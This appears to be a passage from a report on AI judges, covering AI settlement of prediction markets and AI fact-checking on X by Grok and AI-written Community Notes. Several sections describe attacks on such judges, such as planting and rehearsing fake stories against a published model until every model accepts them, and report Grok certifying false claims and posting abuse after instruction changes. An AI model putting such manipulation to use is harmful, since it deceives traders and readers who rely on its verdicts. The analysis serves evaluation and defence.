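The procedure takes little effort when the facts are plain, as they usually are. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) reports disputes in 558 of 140,582 Polymarket markets, or 0.4 per cent, up to October 2025. But the procedure depends on somebody watching for false proposals. A trader with 50,000 contracts on the losing side could post a $750 bond, propose a false outcome and collect $50,000 if nobody objected within two hours. In July 2025, UMA proposed a version of its system that lets Polymarket change the bond, the challenge period and who may propose outcomes, according to Polymarket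 Guide's *Polymarket's Response*.

### The Zelensky suit market

In 2025, Polymarket ran a market on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit in public between 22 May and 30 June. Its trading volume exceeded $200 million. Zelensky went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, which some traders called a suit, while others objected that he wore no tie or that the pieces did not match. The BBC and the *New York Post* described the outfit as a suit, according to a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*. People proposed both "Yes" and "No" as the answer, and others challenged each proposal, so the question went to UMA's token holders, who chose "No".

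The argument was about the meaning of the word "suit", and reasonable people could have ruled either way. Everyone could see the photographs, and better evidence about the clothes would not have settled it. *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles*, published by Gensyn, which is developing such systems, reports that the "No" side relied on an earlier ruling that a similar outfit was not a suit. It proposes more precise wording for such cases. Defining a suit as a jacket and trousers in the same cloth would have helped here, but whoever wrote the rule would have had to foresee the outfit.

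The same difficulty arose again in June 2026, when a $345 million market on peace with Iran went into dispute because an interim agreement might not have met the contract's requirement of a "permanent" peace (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*).

Polymarket can also add "additional context" to a market's rules after trading has begun. The crypto exchange MEXC relays a CoinDesk account of a roughly $79 million market on whether the company Strategy would sell any bitcoin by 31 May. On 1 June, Strategy filed a document disclosing sales between 26 and 31 May. Polymarket added that confirmation from outside the market's time frame did not count, and UMA's voters chose "No", so traders who had correctly predicted a sale in May lost. A nearly identical market with a 30 June deadline settled as "Yes".

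The suit market also raised the question of whether UMA's voters had bet on the outcome. UMA's co-founder, Hart Lambur, rejected claims of manipulation, and the vote alone is not enough to tell who was right. A later *Wall Street Journal* analysis linked at least 60 per cent of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts, according to Finance Magnates' *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*. Having an account does not prove a stake in a particular dispute, but in roughly one dispute in five, at least one voter had a direct financial interest in the result.

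A few holders also dominate the voting. Bloomberg's *Nine Crypto Whales Dominate Polymarket Disputes Worth Billions* found that nine anonymous wallets effectively control the most contested decisions. The procedure decided 230 contracts in April 2026, up from 79 six months earlier, and those 230 had more than $1 billion in trading. Gensyn adds that these wallets almost always end up on the winning side. Wallets with close to half of all votes would usually win even if they voted honestly and had no bets, so their record doesn't by itself show misconduct.

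The market for credit default swaps, which pay out when a borrower defaults, had this problem before UMA did. Committees of major market participants vote on whether a default has occurred, and a16z crypto notes that critics accuse them of opacity and conflicts of interest too. Polymarket's losing traders have had little recourse. According to Polymarket Guide, neither Polymarket nor UMA had ever refunded anyone over a disputed proposal as of 2025. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reports on a lawsuit alleging that the process is open to manipulation.

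### Fixing the model before trading begins

In the a16z crypto article, Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, argues for replacing voters with an AI judge that nobody can change once a market opens. The market's creator would record on the blockchain the exact language model version and prompt, along with the sources the model may consult. Traders could inspect all of this before betting. After the event, the model would run with that prompt, and its answer would determine who gets paid. For the footbridge, the prompt might direct the model to the city's website and two local newspapers.

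The first advantage is that nobody could add context after trading began, as Polymarket did in the Strategy market. The model also owns no tokens and places no bets, so a trader cannot bribe it. An attacker who wanted to change its answer would have to corrupt its sources or, long beforehand, its training data. Hall considers both more costly and less certain than bribing a voter. Anyone who doubted a result could check which model, prompt and sources produced it, whereas decisions by UMA's anonymous voters are harder to check.

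The article's publisher, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), has an interest in the outcome because it invests in the field, where companies would gain if traders trusted settlements more. In a disclaimer, the firm attributes the article's views to individuals rather than to itself. Hall admits several weaknesses in the scheme, and they deserve more weight than he gives them.

The most obvious way to attack an AI judge is to falsify its sources. Somebody allegedly edited an online map to influence a Polymarket contract on territorial control in Ukraine. In April 2026, a market on the temperature in Paris settled on the reading of a single airport sensor, which disagreed with all the other weather data for the city. According to Gensyn, a trader made more than $21,000, and the authorities are investigating whether someone tampered with the sensor, perhaps with a hairdryer.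 An AI judge that had to rely on that map or sensor would have returned the same wrong answer. If the list of sources is published, attackers also know which ones to target. Hall recommends using many overlapping sources, which makes an attack harder.

Sources can also fail without an attacker. One market on when a US government shutdown would end relied on the Office of Personnel Management's website. President Trump signed the funding bill on 12 November, but the office didn't update its site until the 13th, and traders who had picked the right day lost. Committing to the sources in advance would have locked in this mistake.

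Publishing the model and prompt also lets attackers rehearse. Someone who wants a false "Yes" on the footbridge could write a hundred versions of a fake news story, run the published model on each, and plant only the one that changes its answer. They couldn't practise this way on a human committee. Gensyn argues that the mistakes models make without any attack also follow patterns an attacker can learn, such as a tendency to side with whichever account sounds more confident. A secret prompt would make rehearsal harder, but traders would lose the transparency that fixing the prompt was meant to provide.

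Hall argues that a model can make ordinary mistakes as long as it is predictable, since traders who know how it tends to err can allow for it. That protects sophisticated traders, but they will also bet on any misreading they expect, so the price becomes a forecast of the model's answer rather than of the event. Hall makes the same complaint about UMA, where prices mix the chance of the event with traders' guesses about how the voters will rule.

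The hardest problem is correcting wrong verdicts. Suppose the model confuses the footbridge with another bridge of the same name and answers "Yes". Everyone can see the error, but the system pays out anyway. Hall leaves obviously wrong answers to "ongoing governance" by people. If those people can overrule a verdict after the event, traders again have to worry about who they are and what they have bet on. But if they can change only future markets, traders who lost money because of the error get nothing back.

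### Letting voters overrule the model

Gensyn proposes a compromise in which a fixed model gives the first answer and token holders can overturn it only by a large majority. A high threshold makes it hard for an attacker to overturn a correct answer but easy to protect a wrong one.

Let ε be the share of questions the model gets wrong and α the share of votes needed to overturn its answer. When the model is right, an attacker needs α of the votes to force a false result. When it is wrong, an attacker who wants the error to stand needs only 1 − α to block the correction. Gensyn scores the ease of each attack and weights it by how often the opportunity arises, which gives (1 − ε)(1 − α) for the first and εα for the second. The system's vulnerability is the larger of these two values, and it is smallest when they are equal, at α = 1 − ε. For a model that errs 5 per cent of the time, the best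 threshold is 95 per cent, which gives a vulnerability of 0.95 × 0.05, or 4.75 per cent. By the same measure, a system whose first answer bettors can influence, as at UMA, has a vulnerability of at least 50 per cent.

The 4.75 per cent score measures how easy an attack is, not how often attacks succeed. At a 95 per cent threshold, anyone with slightly more than 5 per cent of the votes could keep a wrong answer in place, and Gensyn itself reports that nine wallets hold nearly half of UMA's votes. The result also depends heavily on ε. For a model that errs on 17 per cent of questions, the best threshold is 83 per cent and the vulnerability is about 14 per cent.

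The protection described in Gensyn's analysis works better against an attacker who plans in advance and needs the model to make one particular mistake. If a question has ten possible answers and the model spreads its errors over the nine wrong ones, few of those errors will help the attacker. But most contracts in this period of the market's history are yes-or-no questions, which have only one wrong answer, so every error gives that answer.

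### Agreement with UMA's decisions

Wen and colleagues tested whether AI judges could replace UMA's voters, using the 259 markets that had been disputed and had reached a final result. They told five models with web access to apply Polymarket's rules and to use only information from before UMA's decision. Each model answered three times, and its majority answer counted.

DeepSeek V3.1 matched UMA's result in 232 markets (89.58 per cent), Qwen Max in 231 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in 228. GPT-4o matched it in 203, and a version of GPT-4o built for web search matched it in 185 (71.43 per cent). The web-search version agreed with UMA less often than the ordinary GPT-4o but was more consistent, giving the same answer all three times in 86 per cent of markets, compared with 64 per cent.

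These figures measure agreement with UMA, which is the same as accuracy only if UMA was right. In the suit market, a model gained a point for answering "No" and lost one for answering "Yes", although nobody has shown that "No" was correct. If UMA's results were wrong in 20 of the 259 markets, a perfect judge would agree with UMA only 92 per cent of the time. DeepSeek, which matched UMA in 232 markets, could then have been right in as few as 212, if it copied all 20 errors, or as many as 252, if it avoided them all. UMA is most likely to be wrong in disputed markets, so they are a poor source of reference verdicts. If bettors swayed some of the votes, a model that learned to match UMA perfectly would also reproduce their influence.

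Two details of the experiment make the agreement less impressive. The restriction on looking past the decision date was only an instruction in the prompt, so a model could have seen news of the result. Wen and colleagues also give a typical history of a disputed market as proposed, disputed, proposed, resolved. Under Polymarket's rules, that sequence means nobody challenged the second proposal, so no token vote took place. In such markets the models matched an unchallenged proposal, which is probably easier than predicting a close vote.

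In a second experiment, four models read the rules of 549 markets that were later disputed and 549 that were not, and classified each as disputed or not. Claude was right 57 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 40 per cent, where guessing would score 50. Wen and colleagues conclude that the wording has little to do with whether a dispute arises, and that later events matter more. But GPT-4o's result is evidence against this. Across 1,098 markets, 40 per cent is too far below half to be chance, and reversing all its answers would have scored 60 per cent, so the rules contained some signal that the model misinterpreted. A platform that wants to use AI to catch ambiguous wording before a market opens would need a better method than asking a model to predict disputes.

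### Three models on 1,189 questions

Kota's study avoids some of these problems by using ordinary settled markets instead of disputed ones. The test set was 1,189 yes-or-no Kalshi questions that closed after May 2025, with Kalshi's settlements as the reference verdicts. For each question, a search tool retrieved up to ten sources, which went to three models: DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B and an OpenAI model (named as GPT-5 nano in the paper's text but GPT-4o in its results tables). Each model returned an answer, a confidence score between 0 and 1, and its reasons.

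The best single model, DeepSeek, settled 82.42 per cent of the 1,189 questions correctly and got 209 wrong. A simple majority vote of the three models got 203 wrong. Weighting the votes by confidence reduced that to 197, an accuracy of 83.43 per cent, so the weighted vote corrected a net 12 questions compared with DeepSeek alone. Kota calls this improvement statistically significant, but the study's tests compare the voting methods only with each other and with debate, not with DeepSeek alone.

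Voting would help much more than this if the models made their mistakes independently. Each was wrong on about 18 per cent of questions. A majority vote fails when two or all three models are wrong. Exactly two would be wrong about 8 per cent of the time (3 × 0.18² × 0.82), and all three about 0.6 per cent of the time (0.18³). Majority voting would then be right 91.4 per cent of the time and leave about 102 wrong settlements, half the actual number. All three models would be wrong together on about 7 questions, but they were wrong together on 114. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77 per cent of the time.

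Kota's examples show how models come to share errors. One question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host *Saturday Night Live* in its 51st season. He did, but none of the ten sources mentioned it, and all three models answered "No". Another was whether the S&P 500 share index would pass 6,699.99 before 2026. The search had returned only forecasts from 2023 and 2024, and the models treated the lack of an observed value as evidence that the index had never reached that level.

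In a third case, the question was whether the first budget bill of its kind to become law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. The sources implied cuts of about $825 billion, but all three models answered "No" because no source explicitly confirmed that the bill had become law.

The Glen Powell failure came from the shared sources, not the models' reasoning. Kota classes the S&P 500 case as an error of reasoning about time, because the models confused an event that had not happened with one that their sources were too old to report. Kota gave every model the same sources to compare how they reason, which must have raised the number of shared errors. Models that searched separately might have done better, though the S&P 500 and Medicaid cases suggest that models also share habits of reasoning. Chainlink, a company that supplies data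 to blockchains, had raised a similar doubt after an earlier test of GPT-4o on 1,660 Polymarket outcomes. In *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development*, Vass, Ward and Zintus-art (2025) reported 89.3 per cent accuracy but questioned whether combining models removes biases that come from overlapping training data.

Both studies found large differences between subjects. GPT-4o was right on 99.7 per cent of Chainlink's sports questions and 84.3 per cent of its political ones. Kota's weighted vote scored 92.9 per cent on sports, 79.4 on politics and 58 on companies, below the 59 per cent that answering "No" to every question would have scored on the whole set. A trader can therefore learn little about a particular market from average accuracy. These models are all well behind those of late 2026, so the error rates have probably fallen. But better reasoning alone would not have identified Glen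 Powell, because the sources didn't mention him.

### Debate between models

Kota also let the models debate. Each model answered alone, then read the other two models' anonymous answers and reasons, and could revise its answer. Accuracy fell to about 76 per cent, lower than that of any model working alone. Kota attributes the drop to confident but mistaken models persuading correct ones to change their answers.

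That may happen, but too rarely to explain the fall. Across the whole experiment, the models changed 45 answers from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, a net loss of two. Before they saw each other's reasons, the models had already agreed on the wrong answer to about 198 questions, compared with 114 when they voted independently. Those 84 additional errors account for roughly the whole difference between debate and majority voting. Something else in the set-up, perhaps the different prompt, must have made the first answers worse. The study gives no reason to add debate to a settlement system, but it is weak evidence that debate itself misleads models.

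### Escalation by disagreement

Disagreement between models is more useful as a warning. Kota grouped the questions by whether the three models agreed and whether their average confidence was above or below the median of 0.91.

| Independent answers | Questions | Majority answer correct | Wrong settlements |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agree, high confidence | 563 | 97.87% | 12 |
| All agree, lower confidence | 415 | 75.42% | 102 |
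| Two against one | 211 | 57.82% | 89 |

When the models split, their majority was barely better than a coin toss. This suggests settling a market automatically only if all three models agree with high confidence, and escalating the rest to people. The models would then decide 563 questions, or 47 per cent, with 12 errors, and people would decide the other 626. If people were right 95 per cent of the time, they would add about 31 errors, for a total of 43 instead of 197 under the weighted vote.

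People still handle more than half the questions under this rule, including nearly all the hard ones, so it saves less labour than it might seem. On a platform that settled 10,000 such contracts a month, the AI judges would get about 100 wrong without anyone checking. The true number could be higher, because Kota used the same questions to choose the confidence cut-off and to measure the result. The 1,189 questions also come from only 703 markets, so some errors are not independent.

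The rule also misses errors that all the models make with confidence. If a planted story convinced two models but not the third, the disagreement would send the case to a person, as Kota points out. But an attacker who knows which three models the platform uses can keep rewriting the story until it convinces all of them.

Some of these errors might be detected if the models could decline to answer. Kota's prompt forced a choice between "Yes" and "No" and told the models to use their best judgement when the evidence was ambiguous. A model given only old forecasts of the S&P 500 ought to report that the evidence is insufficient. UMA built an experimental bot that can answer "Too Early" when evidence is lacking and costs about half a cent per question. Kota recommends adding a similar option and escalating any case where a model uses it.

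Who receives the escalated cases also matters. If Polymarket adopted this rule and kept its current voters, the 626 difficult questions would go to UMA's token holders, some of whom would have bets on them. The AI judges would decide the easy questions, which UMA's procedure already handles well.

### How platforms settle markets in late 2026

Neither Kalshi nor Polymarket's international platform leaves the final decision to a language model. Kalshi comes closest to using an AI judge in daily work. The Paypers' *Kalshi develops AI agent to test prediction market contracts* reports that one employee enters an outcome, a second makes an independent determination, and an AI agent called Harrison checks whether both match its own suggested answer. People reach the verdict and the AI reviews it, which is the reverse of human sign-off. If the employees do not see Harrison's answer first, a mismatch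 warns, with little extra work, that the employees or Harrison may have made a mistake.

Harrison also tests the wording of new contracts. Kalshi had earlier run a market on whether a Netflix executive would say "Warner Bros" on an earnings call in January 2026. The executive said "Warner Brothers", and Kalshi settled the market as "No".

Chainlink can automatically supply the results of Polymarket questions that have a price feed, and it has settled over $7 billion in Polymarket volume, according to CoinGape's *Polymarket Unveils Protocol V2*. UMA handles questions that need interpretation. A new version of Polymarket's software will let markets draw on UMA, Chainlink or other sources, tentatively starting with new markets on 2 November, according to The Block's *Polymarket rolls out V2 upgrade with single ERC-1155 positions contract, pUSD collateral* (2026). This would make it easier to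 add an AI judge, though Polymarket has not announced plans to do so in the upgrade.

Kalshi decides every outcome itself, which at least makes it clear who is responsible. It can also correct mistakes afterwards. When Kalshi wrongly settled some markets on how many games American football teams would win, it went back and paid holders of correct "Yes" contracts the full $1, according to an email to customers printed in *Why Wasn't Kalshi Paying Traders That Won NFL Futures Bets?*. Neither UMA's procedure nor a model fixed in advance provides for such corrections.

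But the correction depended on Kalshi being willing to make it. A committee of Kalshi's board can rule on disputed outcomes, and the company's rules let it settle a market at the last traded price if it considers the outcome impossible to determine. DeFi Rate's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)* found no independent appeal and no ombudsman. A trader who had lost money on a wrongly settled Oscars market said the remaining option was to yell at the company on Discord.

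## Fact-checks on X: Grok's answers and AI-written Community Notes

X, the social network formerly called Twitter, offers two ways to have an AI system check a public statement. Since March 2025, users have been able to reply to a post with "@grok is this true?" and get a public answer from Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. The other way is Community Notes, a programme in which volunteers propose short corrections to posts. X displays a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Since September 2025, AI accounts have also been able to write these notes.

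Grok judges claims itself, and its answers are published at once. AI accounts can also draft Community Notes, but a crowd of users decides which ones are displayed, much like human sign-off by many people instead of one. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) compared Grok with Community Notes on 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok about in January and February 2026. Half of Grok's answers arrived within 59 seconds. Only 3.3 per cent of the posts received a displayed note, and the median note appeared 7.3 hours after somebody first asked Grok. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) studied 169,137 exchanges and found that Grok's replies typically reach small audiences, whereas everyone who sees a post also sees its note.

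The two systems can also make different mistakes. Grok can declare a post true, and did so for 51.4 per cent of the posts on which it gave a clear verdict. Community Notes contributors wrote 2,981 notes defending posts in the sample, but X displayed none of them because its software excludes such notes. A displayed note can therefore wrongly reject an accurate post, but only Grok can certify a false post as true.

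### How Community Notes decides what to display

A contributor who writes a note marks the post as "potentially misleading" or "not misleading" and explains why. Other contributors rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which the software counts as 1, 0.5 and 0. It then looks for the numbers that best reproduce all the ratings under this formula:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's score + (rater's leaning × note's slant)

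The software infers each rater's leaning from past ratings, by finding who tends to agree with whom, without using any stated politics. In practice, these leanings line up closely with left and right. The note's score is what remains after the formula accounts for lenient raters and political sympathy.

Suppose a post claims that a footbridge cost $40 million, and two notes dispute the figure. Eighty left-leaning raters (leaning −1) and 20 right-leaning raters (leaning +1) rate both notes. All 80 on the left find the first note helpful and none of the 20 on the right do, so it has 80 per cent approval. The note's slant explains this split completely, and the formula predicts that a rater in the middle (leaning 0) would give it 0.5. Seventy per cent of each group find the second note helpful, which is less support overall, but the formula predicts that the same middle rater would give it 0.7.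 If the average rating for all notes is 0.5, the first note scores 0 and the second 0.2.

X displays a note, with the status "Currently Rated Helpful", if its score passes a fixed threshold, but most notes never get a verdict. The software pulls every score towards zero, and only a large number of ratings can overcome the pull (Li and Bakker, 2026, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*). A separate filter stops notes whose early ratings split sharply along political lines, even if most raters liked them, according to Purnell's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), a study for the R Street Institute, a US think tank.

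This rule makes it hard for one political camp to take over the system by voting as a bloc. But it measures agreement between opposing camps, which is a good guide to accuracy only when people in both are willing to accept unwelcome facts.

### How often Grok agrees with fact-checkers

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and to Perplexity, a rival AI service with its own account on X, between February and September 2025. When both services rated the same post, they agreed 52.6 per cent of the time. In 13.6 per cent of cases, one rated the post true and the other false.

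Renault and his colleagues also had human fact-checkers rate 100 of the posts. Grok agreed with them 54.5 per cent of the time and Perplexity 57.7 per cent. The fact-checkers agreed with one another only 64.0 per cent of the time, so an AI that always gave the same ratings as one of them would have scored about 64 per cent against the others. That is a more realistic ceiling than 100 per cent, and Grok was 9.5 points below it.

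Low agreement among the fact-checkers also makes it hard to say how often Grok was right. Suppose every post were simply true or false and everyone made mistakes independently. Two fact-checkers who are each right with probability p would agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so 64 per cent agreement means that each is right about 76 per cent of the time. Grok would then have to be right on about 59 per cent of posts to agree with them 54.5 per cent of the time. A revised version of the preprint, which Wack and Warren cite, puts agreement at 57.9 per cent for the Grok-3 model and 59.3 per cent among the fact-checkers, on 188 posts. The same calculation then gives an accuracy of 68 per cent for Grok and 72 per cent for a fact-checker. A change of a few points in the agreement rates can therefore move Grok's estimated accuracy from well below a fact-checker's to nearly equal to it.

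Some of the disagreement probably reflects ambiguity rather than error. A post can contain a correct figure and still mislead, and one fact-checker may call it true where another calls it mixed. The same ambiguity affects comparisons with Community Notes. Glauser (2026), in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*, reports the preprint's finding that the two bots called true between 21 and 28 per cent of the posts that notes had marked as misleading. That range may overstate how often the bots certified false claims. When Wack and Warren examined displayed notes on posts that Grok had judged true, 37.4 per cent of the notes addressed framing, missing context, outdated information or side details without disputing the main claim, so Grok and the note could both be right.

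Agreement between two bots is even weaker evidence. During the Israel-Iran war of June 2025, the Grok and Perplexity accounts both confirmed a false claim that Chinese cargo planes had carried military aid to Iran, according to NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites. Kota found the same problem of shared errors among models settling prediction markets.

Versions of Grok that developers can access directly agreed with the fact-checkers more often than the bot on X did, and about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another. Some of the bot's shortfall may have come from the version or set-up that X used. Accuracy also depends on the evidence a model receives. *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, reports on a test of 15 language models on more than 6,000 political claims rated by PolitiFact,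 a US fact-checking organisation. The best set-up scored 0.90 out of 1 when it received relevant summaries of PolitiFact articles, and 0.27 without them. The summaries came from the same organisation as the reference verdicts, so the models often had only to find the answer and read it. The result shows how much an AI fact-checker gains when a person has already checked the claim, but it is weak evidence of how well one handles claims that nobody has checked yet.

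### Grok during the Israel-Iran war

The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), which investigates online disinformation, studied about 130,000 of Grok's posts from the first days of the Israel-Iran war in June 2025. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* describes an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport, supposedly Ben Gurion in Tel Aviv, that got more than 6.8 million views. Users tagged Grok 353 times to ask about the video, and Grok replied 312 times.

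Grok's answers contradicted one another, sometimes within the same minute. Before a Community Note appeared on the post, 31 per cent of Grok's replies said the video showed damage at the Tel Aviv airport. Others placed the scene in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran, and Grok cited captions that were not in the video. Users who asked once could not know that someone else had just received the opposite answer. Bobek and her colleagues found that 76.8 per cent of Grok's users had called on it only once.

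The earliest screenshot with a Community Note dates from 2:39 p.m., and Grok began citing the note a minute later. It cited the note 67 times as evidence that the video was fake, but still sometimes described the footage as real. Grok was more reliable when it only had to say that it could not verify a claim. It did so consistently in more than 170 answers about a rumour that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent and safe in Israel.

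xAI has released several newer models since then, and the evidence from the 2026 conflict is mixed. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that Grok sometimes missed manipulated images and sometimes identified them correctly, citing professional fact-checkers such as the Persian-language service Factnameh.

### AI note writers compared with human ones

Columbia University's Tow Center made the first outside count of AI note writers. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) reported in November that eight AI accounts were writing 5 to 10 per cent of the notes visible each day. Purnell's study, which covers September 2025 to March 2026, found 24 active accounts. They wrote 31,464 of 423,915 notes, or 7.4 per cent, but 13.9 per cent of those that X displayed. Their share of new notes rose from 0.2 per cent in the first month to 12.7 per cent in the last.

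X displayed 18.0 per cent of the AI notes and 8.9 per cent of the human ones. Among the notes that received a verdict of helpful or not helpful, Purnell calculated a success rate of 88.8 per cent for AI notes and 68.5 per cent for human notes.

These figures overstate the advantage of AI. Human contributors marked 17.6 per cent of the posts they wrote about as "not misleading". X never displays such notes, and AI accounts can't submit them. Excluding them raises the human display rate to about 10.9 per cent. AI accounts can also write only about posts on which enough users have requested a note, while human contributors can write about any post, including those few raters will see.

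Li and Bakker avoided much of this problem by comparing notes on the same posts. They ran their own AI account for three months, using Grok to search for evidence and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini to decide whether a post needed a note and to write it. The account produced 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 human notes.

| Comparison | AI notes displayed | Human notes displayed |
|---|---|---|
| All notes, September 2025 to March 2026 (Purnell) | 18.0% | 8.9% |
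| Notes on the same posts (Li and Bakker) | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Same posts, only notes with 30 or more ratings (Li and Bakker) | 27.9% | 27.0% |

Human notes on these posts succeeded twice as often as human notes in general, which suggests that the choice of posts explains much of the gap in Purnell's figures. Li and Bakker attribute the AI's lower display rate to timing. The AI had to wait for user requests, so two-thirds of the human notes on posts with both kinds came first. The scoring software holds back notes with few ratings, and the median AI note collected 22, compared with 51 for the median human note. Among notes with at least 30 ratings, the difference in display rates disappeared.

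The individual ratings favour the AI more clearly. On average, left-leaning raters rated AI notes "helpful" 80 per cent of the time and human notes 68 per cent. The figures were 90 and 77 per cent for raters in the middle, and 73 and 67 per cent for right-leaning raters. X labels AI notes as such, but the label did not put raters off enough to cancel the advantage. When one person rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post, however, the ratings were equal in 71 per cent of cases, and the AI note was rated higher in only 54 per cent of the rest. A well-built AI account seems able to write notes at least as acceptable as those of volunteers, and many more of them.

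Neither study checked whether the notes were true. Raters can reward a neutral tone and a respectable source without opening the link, so a false note that offends nobody could score well. Raters do catch some errors. CJR found AI notes written as if Donald Trump were no longer president, and raters kept them off the site. Raters also object to notes on posts that don't need one. Half of the "not helpful" ratings for AI notes included this complaint, against 42 per cent for human notes. Purnell gives the example of a note that correctly explained where a meme character came from, though the post was only a joke.

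A draft note can do harm even if raters never approve it. In October 2025, an AI account named Zesty Walnut Grackle proposed a note claiming that an MSNBC clip of large crowds in Boston dated from 2017. The clip showed that month's "No Kings" protest. X never displayed the note to the public, but contributors could see it, and screenshots spread. Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post that he later deleted, and people accused MSNBC of manipulation. The AI account eventually acknowledged its mistake.

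### Why contested claims go uncorrected

Adding more AI writers cannot help when raters do not agree. NewsGuard identified posts on X that spread false claims about the US midterm elections of November 2026 and found notes on only 13 of them, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says*. The other 93.1 per cent, which had no notes, included at least four false claims by Musk.

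In Agents of Influence's *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, the builder of an AI account that writes notes about elections describes a false story about the politician James Talarico. The story drew more than a hundred proposed notes on posts by large accounts, but only about 2 per cent of them had reached "helpful" status when the builder checked. The bot also has trouble finding evidence because many state and local government websites block automated visitors, so it often has to wait until a journalist has published what an election official has already announced.

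X restricts how much a contributor can write if too few of their notes succeed, so the builder had the bot write about health as well to improve its record. Notes on harmless subjects such as the causes of body odour did well, while notes on the safety of Covid vaccines drew hostile ratings. This gives any operator who wants to keep writing a reason to avoid the claims that most need correction. Purnell's data suggest that AI accounts still do better than people on politics, where X displayed 15.8 per cent of AI notes and 5.7 per cent of human ones, though the same doubts about the choice of posts apply.

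Grok has no such incentive and can post an answer without anyone's agreement. It will answer a question about vaccines or election fraud as readily as one about body odour, which is an advantage on subjects where a note is unlikely to appear.

### What AI fact-checks do to belief

In a survey experiment with 1,592 US participants, Renault, Mosleh and Rand found that reading an AI fact-check made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in similar studies. Participants' responses depended on their party when they knew the verdict came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. On X, people who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the opposite was true of Perplexity.

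If this continues, each side may end up with its own fact-checker. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) offers some evidence against that, since chatbots in its experiment reduced trust in false headlines whether or not readers thought the chatbot shared their politics. Both results can be true if people react more to what they know about Grok and its owner than to a general sense of a chatbot's leanings.

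AI fact-checks can damage beliefs as well as correct them. The same experiment found that they significantly changed trust in news when they were wrong or inconclusive. An earlier experiment, reported in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023), showed that they can leave readers worse at telling true headlines from false ones. Participants in such studies cannot easily tell a good verdict from a bad one, and neither can users on X, so the average benefit depends on how often the AI is right about the claims people ask about.

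### When the platform owns the judge

Musk controls both X and Grok, and Grok fact-checks posts about him, his companies and his political opponents. He has also said he wants to change its answers. Social Media Today's *X Tests Collaborative AI-Powered Community Notes* cites his repeated statements that he has worked to make Grok "less woke".

Changes to Grok's instructions have already drastically altered its answers. vc.ru's *«Grok, это правда?»*, a Russian report, says that in May 2025 Grok brought up white farmers in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. In July it posted abuse under names such as "MechaHitler", which xAI blamed on a code update that made it follow outdated instructions. People noticed because the answers were bizarre. If xAI told Grok to be slightly more generous to claims about one company, the change would be harder to notice because each verdict would still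 seem plausible.

The available evidence does not show a general bias towards the political right. Both Grok and Perplexity rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often than other posts, as professional fact-checkers and crowds did in earlier research. But an average over many thousands of posts cannot rule out interference on a few subjects. Someone could look for such interference by comparing Grok's answers to claims about Musk's businesses with its answers to similar claims about competitors, before and after each update.

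Even a clean result would not settle whether Grok is a legitimate judge. The user who tags Grok chose it, but the person who wrote the post and the people who read the answer did not. Its owner can change Grok, its instructions and the terms of access at will. In March 2026, vc.ru reported that X had limited the feature to subscribers paying at least $8 a month, although Wack and Warren say the limit applies only when demand is high.

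Outsiders can examine Community Notes more closely than Grok's answers. X publishes the notes, the ratings and the scoring code, which is how Wack and Warren found the exact lines of code that stop notes defending a post from appearing on the site. Grok's answers are also public, but only 30 per cent of those in Wack and Warren's sample named a source or gave a link, and another 60 per cent referred vaguely to reports or searches. But X has not published who operates the AI accounts that write notes or which models they use.

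In February 2026, X began to test Collaborative Notes, in which an AI drafts a Community Note at a contributor's request and others rate it and suggest changes. At first, only contributors with a strong record could request drafts. Clubic's *Sur X, Grok s'invite dans les notes de la communauté* says the drafting model is probably Grok. Punto Informatico's *Grok scrive le Community Notes, cosa significa per chi legge* adds that the system decides whether a revised version is better and should replace the old one. Raters still control what the public sees, so the conflict of interest is much smaller than with Grok's direct answers, but the model of X's owner gains influence over which facts and sources the raters consider.

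### Who can get a wrong answer corrected

Suppose Grok tells a reader that an accurate post about the footbridge is false. The post's author can tag Grok to dispute this and may get a better answer, but the first reply stays up. A Community Note on that reply would warn later readers, but one is unlikely to appear because contributors rarely deal with replies. Of the 5,384 replies in Wack and Warren's data, one had a displayed note.

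The author of a post with a wrong note has a somewhat better chance of getting it corrected. A note's status can change as more ratings arrive, and contributors can write a note defending the post, which other raters can see but the public cannot. X tells authors about a note only after it has been visible for six hours, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts*, and that delay may still do harm. People who liked, reposted or replied to the post are notified after 24 hours. Musk announced in July 2026 that they would also get a direct message.

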